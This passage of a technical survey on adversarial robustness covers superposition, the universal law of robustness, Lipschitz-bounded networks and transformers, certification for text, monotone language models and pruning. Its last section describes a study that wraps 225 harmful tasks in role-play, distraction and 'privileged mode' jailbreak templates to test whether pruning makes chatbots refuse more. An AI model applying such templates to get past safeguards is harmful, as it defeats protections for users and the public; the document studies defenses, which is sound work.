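| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, the network did not need superposition, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. In networks with superposition, the overlaps between features predicted the attacks. Predicted and actual attacks had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements of features. They succeeded 98% of the time when the training data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 5% of the time when the data allowed the arrangement to vary.

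Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but that they have not shown it to be necessary. Their results on image classifiers support this caution. They put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, and varied the layer's width. Accuracy under a weak attack was 11.5% with one dimension for every five classes and 13.8% with one dimension per class. Removing the pressure for superposition at that layer therefore barely improved robustness, although that pressure may have remained strong in earlier layers.

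*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with the MIT team's features. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Networks trained to withstand attacks dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them. This is the expected result if robustness means giving up fragile features. But Elimadi made the faint features thirty times weaker than the strong ones, so the networks lost little by dropping them.

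### The universal law of robustness

There is also a mathematical argument that robustness takes a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, compared the number of parameters (adjustable weights) that a model needs to fit its training data with the number it needs to fit them smoothly. Fitting n data points takes about n parameters. If each point has d dimensions, fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes about nd. For a model with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant L must satisfy, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

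L ≥ √(nd / p).

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and small changes to them change the model's output only slightly.
- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than that noise should allow. In other words, it has memorized some of the noise.
- The data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

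The proof starts with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is L, and labels that are −1 or 1 with equal probability. By isoperimetry, the function can't be near 1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so one of the two values must be rare, with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). To fit n random labels, the function has to be near that rare value on a good fraction of the points, and the chance of this is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits the data is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

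MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each. If we take the law at face value and ignore its constants, a model with 60,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least √784, or 28. If inputs have a length of about 1, a constant of 28 allows the output to go from −1 to 1 when the input moves by a fourteenth of its length. To lower the bound to 1, the model would need 60,000 × 784 parameters, or about 47 million.

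Real digits don't fill all 784 dimensions, so Bubeck and Sellke tried effective dimensions between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. They compared this with an earlier experiment in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The estimate matches the experiment only roughly, but it is much closer than the 10,000 or so parameters the classical rule would give.

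For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They called this exercise "highly speculative," and the result depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they assumed was about a hundredth of the number of values in an image, or roughly 2,000. They also cited a published estimate of about 40, which would give 14 million × 40, or 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached.

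Later work has extended and weakened the law. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a version that covers the error measures commonly used to train classifiers. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without the isoperimetry assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

### Is a smaller model safer?

Under the law, removing three quarters of a neural network's parameters doubles its minimum Lipschitz constant, provided that it still fits its data. Shrinking a model therefore differs from removing code in ordinary software, which usually leaves less to attack. Training a small model to imitate a large one doesn't avoid the increase, because Bubeck and Sellke proved that imitation improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

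Superposition raises a similar worry. Microsoft could turn off a Windows service without affecting the others, but when a developer removes dimensions from a network, the remaining features have to overlap more unless some of them are removed too. Stevinson and colleagues found a hint of this with weight decay, the same kind of penalty that shrinks leftover weights in Melamed's account. Increasing it twentyfold reduced the effective number of dimensions in a vision transformer from 29 to 6, and attacks began to follow the overlaps between classes much more closely. In that experiment, they measured the pattern of the attacks but not their success rate.

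*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a similar guess that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made in 2018. He thought a network would need to be larger to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify most images correctly.

None of this rules out pruning. The law gives only a minimum, so a large model can still be very sensitive, and a model with far more than nd parameters can lose many of them before the bound matters. The law also doesn't apply to a model that stops training before it memorizes noise. And because it depends only on the number of parameters, only experiments on pruned networks can determine whether a particular weight is useful or left over.

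### Predictive but unapproved

A model shouldn't necessarily use a feature just because it is predictive. Suppose a company trains a model to detect forged invoices, and most of the genuine ones in its records came from a scanner that leaves a faint grain. The grain helps predict which invoices are genuine, so the model will learn to use it, and removing it would lower the model's accuracy on past invoices. But a forger can copy the grain, and the company never meant it to count as evidence, so the model's sensitivity to it is unneeded even though it is useful. The lost accuracy matters, but it was measured on invoices that nobody designed to fool the model.

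The MIT team similarly concluded that ordinary training doesn't favor ears and tails over faint patterns that work equally well, so developers who want a classifier to rely on ears and tails have to build "human priors" into its training. Making a classifier robust doesn't always have to reduce its accuracy. The team described a simple dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that isn't robust.

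### Quirks and features in the same model

The two accounts are compatible because they can apply to different input directions. Melamed's theorem covers directions in which the data never vary, while useful features lie in directions in which they do. That would explain why smaller starting weights made attacks off the data's subspace harder but barely affected attacks within it.

The MIT team accepted that some adversarial examples have other causes. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) had constructed some that exploit only one classifier's quirks. Crawford and colleagues repeated his test by searching for images that fool one network but not others of the same design with different random starting weights. They relabeled these images as in the MIT experiment and trained new classifiers on them, which scored 11.3% and 7.8% on normal photographs, no better than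 guessing. After a random flip, crop, rotation or change of color, the fooled network classified 86% of the images correctly again.

Crawford and colleagues then measured how often ordinary attacks rely on such quirks. They counted an attack as exploiting a quirk if it hardly changed the answers of four other copies of the network. By this measure, 64% of successful attacks exploited quirks when each pixel could change by 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. When larger changes were allowed, most successful attacks used predictive features instead.

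Leftover weights would produce such quirks, since they keep their random starting values and so differ from one copy to the next. But Crawford and colleagues linked the quirks to places where a small change in the input changes the error very abruptly, not to unused directions. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that smooths out such places, reduced the share of quirks at 1/255 from 64% to 28%, and earlier work had found that it does not lower accuracy on normal images. However, it didn't make the predictive features any harder to manipulate. An attacker still had to move an image by an average distance of 0.38, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that distance to 1.61 but lowered accuracy on normal images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

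## Bounding sensitivity everywhere: Lipschitz constraints

A developer who can't tell which of a model's sensitivities an attacker will exploit can try to limit all of them. A Lipschitz constraint caps how fast the output can change as the input changes, at every input and in every direction. The cap limits sensitivity from both leftover weights and predictive patterns, so the developer doesn't need to know which one an attack exploits.

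The main attraction of capping the Lipschitz constant is a proof that no attack within a stated distance can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Feature squeezing, by contrast, caught most of the attacks its designers tried but failed against people who searched harder. Adversarial training, the main empirical alternative, relies on the attacks the developer can find.

### From layers to a certified radius

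A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer can at most double a difference between two inputs, and the second can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most 6. The same holds for any number of layers, so the constant for the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants:

L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_D

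For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the Lipschitz constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Common activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1, so they don't affect the product. Twelve layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 therefore give a bound of 1.5¹², or about 130, while twelve with a norm of 1 give a bound of 1.

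The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every difference unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The true constant equals the product only if each layer stretches most in the direction earlier layers have already stretched.

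A bound on L tells us how far an attacker must move an input to change a classifier's answer. The classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Its margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the runner-up's. If the attacker moves the input by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L × r. The most damaging way to use that movement is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount, L × r/√2 each, which shrinks the gap by √2 × L × r. The answer can't change before the gap reaches zero, so

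certified radius = margin / (√2 × L).

For a margin of 1, the radius is 0.71 when L = 1 and about 0.005 when L = 130, the twelve-layer bound.

A small L does not help by itself. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing all the scores by the same number also divides the margin and L by that number, so the radius stays the same. Training has to produce margins that are large relative to L.

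Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated distance. For images, that distance is often 36/255, or about 0.14. An attacker limited to that distance could change a single color value by 36 of its 255 levels, or every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about two thirds of a level.

### Keeping the weights within bounds

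A matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called its singular values, and the largest of these is the spectral norm. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5, and the developer wants to limit the norm to 1. Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by 3, which leaves 1, 0.33 and 0.17, so it also shrinks the two values that were already within the limit. Capping lowers only the values above the limit, which leaves 1, 1 and 0.5. Making the matrix orthogonal sets all three values to 1, so the layer preserves the length of every vector.

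Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, were an early attempt at the orthogonal version. Newhouse and colleagues describe the method as repeatedly replacing each singular value x with (1 + β)x − βx³. If β is 0.5, a value of 1.2 becomes 0.94, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, and a value of 1 stays the same. This step needs only matrix multiplication, which avoids the slow calculation of the singular values themselves. The inventors of spectral normalization objected that pushing every value towards 1 limits the information a matrix can hold.

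Newhouse and colleagues cap singular values with a similar polynomial, which barely changes small values and shrinks those near the limit. They pair it with Muon, a training algorithm whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. With Muon, even ordinary weight decay bounds the spectral norm of the weights. Each step adds at most the learning rate η to the norm, and decay of strength λ removes a fraction ηλ of it, so the norm can't grow past 1/λ. A decay strength of 0.1 caps it at 10. The more common algorithm, AdamW, doesn't guarantee such a bound because its updates have no fixed maximum spectral norm. In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon achieved both lower error and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

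### What the guarantee costs on images

Chiron and colleagues trained the same kind of CIFAR-10 classifier under a range of fixed bounds. They certified each classifier at a distance of 0.14 and tested it against a standard suite of attacks at a distance of 0.5.

| Bound L during training | Accuracy on normal images | Certified accuracy at 0.14 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
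| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| No bound | 93.0% | none | 0.3% |

The strictest bound did worse than L = 4 on all three measures. Rescaling the scores after training does not change the radius, but the bound during training affects what the model learns, because training rewards confident answers and confidence depends on the size of the scores. If two images from different classes are a distance of 1 apart and L = 1, the gap between the two class scores can change by at most 1.41 between them. A classifier that gets both right with equal confidence can therefore have a margin of at most 0.71 on each, which with two classes corresponds to a confidence of 67%. With L = 32, its confidence in both could be close to 100%.

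The row for L = 128 shows that a certificate can greatly understate robustness. That classifier still correctly classified about a third of the images under attack at 0.5, yet the method could certify fewer than 1% at 0.14. Adversarial training beat every bounded model in the attack test, with 61.9% accuracy under attack and 87.0% on normal images. It produced no certificate, so a stronger attack might lower the 61.9%.

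Chiron and colleagues' own method, released in July 2026, adjusts the bound during training instead of fixing it beforehand. It aims for calibration, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. After each pass through the data, the method finds the number T that would make confidence match accuracy if the model's scores were divided by it, then divides the bound L by T. This tightens the bound when the model is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it when the model is underconfident. Starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same final bound, about 35 on CIFAR-10.

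The resulting classifier scored 86.6% on normal images, and its confidence was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for an ordinary classifier. Its certified accuracy was 34.5% in the main comparison, though the paper also reports 25.8% for what appears to be the same setup. Both are well below the 62.1% for L = 4. Calibration is a sensible way to choose a bound without trying many values, but it doesn't find the most secure one. Changing the training objective to require larger margins raised certified accuracy to 63.1% but lowered normal accuracy to 76.9%, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

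Until recently, classifiers with Lipschitz certificates were small and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled the approach to 2 billion parameters. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and the product bound is much tighter. Earlier methods needed a lot of computation to convert ordinary matrices into orthogonal ones. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by a small rotation, approximated with a few matrix multiplications, and corrects the accumulated error after every pass through the data.

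They also had to let different parts of an image influence one another. The usual tool is convolution, which combines each point with its neighbors. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied to one channel at a time can preserve all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign, and does nothing else. So they shift some channels by one position in each direction and use the orthogonal matrices to mix the results. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

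On ImageNet they trained one model for each of two certified distances:

| Certified distance | Accuracy on normal images | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

The earlier model in the first row was also trained on computer-generated images. The best earlier result without such images was 37.6%. For comparison, the undefended ImageNet classifier in the feature squeezing experiments scored 69.7% on normal images. Even a distance of 1 is small for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, where it again amounts to about two thirds of a level per color value.

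In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at a distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's law that a smooth fit takes more parameters. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy began to fall as models grew, until Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data. With those images, a model with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% accuracy on normal images and 81.7% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.14. Chiron and colleagues' much smaller classifier, which had no bound, achieved about the same accuracy on normal images, so on an easy dataset, scale and extra data can make up for most of the accuracy lost to the bound.

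Randomized smoothing, another way to get certificates, averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, and the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, according to Hu and colleagues, while a Lipschitz certificate needs one.

### Why attention has no bound

Hu and colleagues left out attention, the part of a transformer that lets tokens influence one another, because its sensitivity is hard to control. Attention compares each token's vector with the others by taking dot products, which are sums of the products of matching entries, and then averages the tokens' vectors, giving more weight to those with higher dot products. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* traces the problem to these dot products, which can grow without limit. Both vectors in a dot product depend on the input, so it gets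 steeper as the inputs grow, as squaring does.

As a small example, suppose every vector is a single number and every attention weight matrix is 1. A token with value 0 attends to itself and to two others with values s and −s. Its dot products with all three are zero, so they get equal weight and the output is 0. If the first token's value rises slightly, the positive token gains weight and the negative one loses it, and both changes push the output up. The slope of the output at this point is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, so no fixed cap holds for every s.

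Residual connections also make it harder to keep a transformer's Lipschitz constant small. A transformer adds each block's output to the block's input, so if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. After twelve such additions, the constant can reach 4,096.

Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average in which each of N blocks contributes 1/N, so blocks with a constant of 1 no longer increase the total constant. In attention, they divided the dot products by the number of dimensions instead of its square root. With a further scaling factor, this gives attention a constant of 1 as long as the vectors entering it have a norm of at most 1. They also removed layer normalization, which rescales every vector to a standard size and can greatly magnify differences between very small vectors.

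### A language model with a bound

With these changes, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. The maximum weight norm they allowed controlled how tight the final bound was.

| Largest weight norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
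| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 predicted about half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The bound grows this fast because the constants multiply. In a feed-forward block, two weight matrices with norms of 16 allow a factor of about 227. The bound for attention also depends on the limit on the size of the incoming vectors, which rises from layer to layer as well.

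A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify any input besides the original. For any realistic margin, the certified radius would be around 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit floating-point format is around 10⁻⁴⁵, so no two different inputs in that format are close enough for the certificate to cover both.

The true constant may be far lower. The largest activation (the output of an internal unit) over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, and Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. But an activation's size on ordinary text doesn't measure how quickly it would change under attack. A unit that never exceeds 160 could still swing from −160 to 160 after a slight change of wording, and an attacker would look for inputs that an ordinary batch doesn't contain. The small activations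 did help with training. The bounded models trained stably without layer normalization, whereas the same design with unlimited weights failed to train at all.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness on simple fully connected image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They compared two networks that each scored about 45% on normal images, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. As the attacks grew larger, the network with the lower bound kept its accuracy longer. This supports the link between lower bounds and robustness, but only in weak classifiers of small photographs, and it is not evidence that the bounded language models resist attacks.

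The constraint reduced performance less on smaller tasks. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text better than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

### Constraints designed for text

Even a model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 would offer little protection against changes of wording. Newhouse and colleagues limit each token's embedding to a norm of 1, so swapping one token can move the input by up to 2, and the bound then allows the output to move by up to 20. A useful certificate for text needs a distance measure based on the changes people can make to text.

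*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Edit distance applies only to characters, but a network's inner layers work with sequences of vectors, so the paper uses a related distance that covers those too. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old vector and the new one, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant for this distance, and the constants multiply as before.

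During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer by its Lipschitz constant, which keeps the whole classifier's constant at 1 or below. The certified radius is the margin divided by the classifier's constant, rounded down to a whole number of edits. For example, if the margin is 2.4 and the constant is 1, no combination of two edits can change the answer.

On AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, the best classifier scored 74.80% on the original texts. Its verified accuracy, the counterpart of certified accuracy for images, was 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. The true figure for one edit was 62.07%, found by trying every possible change, up to 85,686 for a single text. The certificate therefore missed more than a third of the texts that were safe. Computing the certificate took about a hundredth of a second per text, whereas the exhaustive check took 29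 seconds and became impractical at two edits.

Verified accuracy varied a lot between datasets. On a fake news detection dataset, it was as high as 91.33% at one edit and 75.33% at two. On SST-2, a set of short movie review excerpts, the best result at two edits was 1.83%. Longer texts were generally easier to certify, probably because a single character matters less in them. Constraining the classifier also lowered its accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, unconstrained models scored 86% to 89%, but none of their predictions could be verified, while constrained models scored 63% to 67%.

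These classifiers have a single convolutional layer and read text one character at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list several obstacles to extending the method to transformers. Attention has no global Lipschitz bound, and changing one character can make a tokenizer split the text quite differently. Transformers that read single characters avoid the tokenizer but tend to perform poorly. Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since "now open" is one edit away from "not open".

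A looser approach penalizes sensitivity without guaranteeing a bound. In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder treat the token embeddings as the input because embeddings, unlike words, can change gradually. They add separate penalties on the sizes of the Jacobian and the Hessian, which measures how quickly the rates in the Jacobian change. Calculating either table in full would take too long, so they estimate its size. For the Jacobian, they multiply it by a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The squared length of the result equals, on average, the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries, so a few random draws give a usable estimate.

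Jukić and Šnajder applied the penalties at every layer of the OPT and Llama 2 language models while fine-tuning them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Average scores rose by 2 to 4.5 percentage points, and the models' confidence became more accurate, so reducing sensitivity doesn't always make a model worse at its task. But the penalties limit the Jacobian only at the texts they are computed on. The model can still be very sensitive to other inputs, so the method can't certify a bound on sensitivity.

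In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of a model's responses instead of their size. A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers an output. They made the feed-forward blocks of T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, monotone along a chosen set of internal directions by replacing each weight v in the constrained part with log(1 + eᵛ), which is always positive. They left attention alone so that the model could still handle negation and contrast. They reason that extra evidence or an extra safety instruction should never weaken the features it supports, and that in ordinary blocks positive and negative weights can cancel these features.

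They tested the model on summarizing news articles. The attack, called HotFlip, uses gradients to find the five most influential tokens in an article and replaces them with tokens chosen to increase the model's error. On 100 articles, it succeeded 69% of the time against the original T5-small and 19% of the time against the monotone version. A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same additional training but no monotonicity, where the attack succeeded 63% of the time. The monotone model scored only slightly lower than this comparison model on a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries (24.2 versus 25.0).

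Cooper and colleagues also present monotonicity as a defense against jailbreaks, but in this test they counted an attack as successful if it damaged a summary. They defined damage in one place as a drop of more than 10% in the overlap score and in another as a rise of more than 10% in the model's error. Neither measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. There is also reason to expect stronger attacks to do better. Cooper and colleagues suggest that monotonicity works partly by weakening the gradients that HotFlip follows, and He and colleagues overcame a similar obstacle when they attacked feature squeezing. Monotonicity doesn't limit steepness, so it can't rule out a large response that a more thorough search might find.

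### The objection that a global bound is too blunt

A global bound limits useful responses as well as exploitable ones. For example, a model may need to react strongly to the word "not", but the bound limits its sensitivity to that word as tightly as to anything else. *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) proposes limiting sensitivity only in the directions in which an attacker would change the input. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the loss fastest. At each step, the method penalizes the model's sensitivity only in that direction.

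Suppose an input can vary in two directions, and the simulated attacker uses only the first. A model with a sensitivity of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second breaks a global bound of 1 but satisfies a directional bound of 1, which applies only to the first direction. Every model that satisfies the global bound also satisfies the directional one. Mumcu and Yilmaz proved that the best model allowed by the directional bound therefore performs at least as well under normal conditions as the best model allowed by the global bound.

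The extra freedom may be smaller than the example suggests. The simulated attacker's direction depends on the model's own sensitivities, so the attacker would normally find a direction with a sensitivity of 10. It would miss that direction only if the resulting change in the output had little effect on the loss. The method also gives up the main advantage of a global bound, because it doesn't limit sensitivity in directions that the simulated attacker never took, and a real attacker could try those. The attacks that Mumcu and Yilmaz analyze are sudden changes in a situation that several AI agents share, such as a spike in demand, which they distinguish from adversarial prompts.

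The other reply to the objection is that enforcing a global bound need not restrict what a model can represent any further than the bound itself does. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* treats a transformer as a function of a query token and its context, the tokens around it. It describes an attention layer that moves the query by a small step, and shows that the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the query if the step is small enough. Transformers built from such layers can approximate any function that outputs a single number as closely as desired, provided that the function has a constant of 1 for the query and some fixed constant C for the context. So no other Lipschitz-bounded design could represent a useful function of this kind that these transformers can't approximate.

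The theorem applies only to inputs within a bounded region, and it proves that suitable weights exist without showing that training would find them. The permitted step size also depends on the range of each layer's inputs, which is hard to estimate. More importantly, the function to be learned must already satisfy the bound, and many language tasks may not. The theorem measures a change in the context by the average distance that its tokens move. Replacing one token in a prompt of 1,000 with another at a distance of 1 moves the context by only 0.001, so if C is 1, the output can change by at most 0.001. For a single "not" to change the output by 1, C would have to be 1,000, and the bound would then also allow an attacker to change the output by 1 with a single token.

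## Removing unneeded parts: pruning and sparsity

Pruning removes some weights or neurons from a trained network and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is more selective than a Lipschitz bound. The security argument for pruning is the one Howard made about Windows, that attackers can't exploit a component that isn't there. The hundred idle weights in the worked example are the ideal case for pruning.

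Developers already prune networks to make them smaller and need less compute. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites reports that pruning can remove more than 90% of a network's connections with no loss of accuracy. If so many connections contribute nothing on normal inputs, removing them looks like an easy way to reduce the attack surface, although it is difficult to work out which parts are unneeded.

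### Weights, neurons and activations

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and therefore a million weights. If a developer sets 200,000 of those weights to zero, the weights are 20% sparse. All the neurons remain, but a change in the input can reach them through fewer connections. Removing a whole neuron means deleting all 1,000 of its incoming weights, so it can't respond to any input.

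Unlike pruning, activation sparsity keeps all of the network's weights, but most neurons output zero on any given input. ReLU causes some of this sparsity, and developers can increase it by penalizing large activations during training. The neurons that are usually inactive remain in the network, so an attacker can still look for inputs that activate them.

### How WANDA chooses what to remove

The simplest pruning methods delete the smallest weights. WANDA, a method from 2023, also considers the size of the input that each weight multiplies. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, give the score for the weight that connects input j to neuron i as

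Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖.

WANDA computes ‖Xⱼ‖ by running a sample of text, the calibration data, through the model, squaring the value of input j at every token, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A weight's score measures how much deleting it would change the neuron's total over the whole sample. WANDA ranks each neuron's incoming weights separately and deletes the lowest-scoring share. The method doesn't need retraining.

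For example, a weight of 0.5 on an input with a norm of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on an input with a norm of 2 scores 0.2. WANDA deletes the larger weight first because its input is almost always close to zero.

"Unused" therefore means unused on the calibration data. If an input is always zero in that data, its weight scores 0, however large the weight is. Deleting a weight with this score can close off a route of attack, if only an attacker's text would activate the input, but it can also remove a safeguard, if the input is a sign that a request is dangerous and the calibration data contains no dangerous requests.

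WANDA also considers inputs one at a time, so it can miss combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data and have weights of 3 and −2. On the data, they act like a single input with a weight of 1. But an attacker who raises the first and lowers the second by 0.1 each shifts the total by 0.5. Neither weight scores close to zero, and deleting either one would change the model's normal output a lot. The unexercised directions in Melamed's proof can be combinations like this.

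### What pruning did for image classifiers

Guo and colleagues first analyzed linear classifiers and found that the effect of sparsity depends on how one measures distance, as in the worked example. Few nonzero weights help when the attacker can change every pixel by a limited amount, but not when the limit applies to straight-line distance. For ReLU networks, they proved that an upper bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant falls as weights become sparser, whichever distance one uses.

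They repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the network. Across four network designs trained on handwritten digits or small photographs, resistance to attack rose with moderate sparsity and fell once the network became too sparse. They found the same pattern with sparse activations. The table shows their results for two digit classifiers under the fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

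| Network | Zero activations before the last layer | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% |
| Fully connected | 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% |
| Fully connected | 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% |
| Convolutional | 51% | 99.1% | 73.9% |
| Convolutional | 97.5% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Convolutional | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% |

Accuracy on normal images is a poor guide to how much of a network can safely be removed. The network in the last row was as accurate on normal images as the least sparse one but noticeably easier to fool. Guo and colleagues also tested a published network with 99% of its weights removed. Its accuracy under attack was 67.9%, compared with 78.9% for the full version, and an attacker needed to move an image only 1.74 units in straight-line distance to fool it, instead of 2.72. If a smooth fit takes more parameters, as Bubeck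 and Sellke's law implies, heavy pruning should eventually make a network easier to fool.

These were simple attacks on networks without any other defense, and Guo and colleagues noted that two other teams working at the same time had contradicted each other. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) instead pruned networks that had already been through adversarial training, then repeated that training. On a dataset of 200 kinds of object, one network's accuracy under attack rose from 14.4% to 17.3% after pruning removed 90% of its weights. But all twelve pruned versions of another network, trained on CIFAR-10, were slightly less accurate under attack than the original, which scored 44.7%. Pruning often did little harm to these networks' robustness, but it didn't reliably improve it.

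### Pruning a chatbot to resist jailbreaks

Hasan and colleagues tested whether WANDA could make language models harder to jailbreak. They wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories, including misinformation and cybercrime, and inserted each task into ten jailbreak templates, for 2,250 prompts. Four templates give the model a role to play, three draw its attention to another task, and three supposedly put it in a mode with special privileges.

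They used three models with 7 billion parameters each: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They pruned only the attention layers, to a sparsity of 10%, 20% or 30%, and didn't retrain the models. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo then sorted the replies into refusals, failed attempts and successful answers. They counted any reply other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak.

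At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across the five categories. At 30%, it was less safe than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately. Mistral, which refused the least to begin with, showed no real improvement. Of the three, only LLaMA-2 Chat had been trained for safety with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. Pruning may therefore strengthen a tendency to refuse that a model already has, but it didn't create one.

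At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat lost little capability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its score on grade-school math problems fell from 19.7% to 18.2%. At 30% sparsity, the math score was 15.5%. Pruning only the attention layers improved safety more than pruning the feed-forward layers or all layers.

Hasan and colleagues think pruning makes the jailbreak template less likely to draw the model's attention away from the harmful task. They measured how much of the attention from the task's words goes to other task words and how much goes to the template. The share that stays within the task was highest at 20% sparsity, where the refusal rate was also highest. If the template shouldn't affect whether the model refuses, this looks like a reduction in unneeded sensitivity. But they compared only four levels of sparsity, so the two peaks could easily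 coincide by chance.

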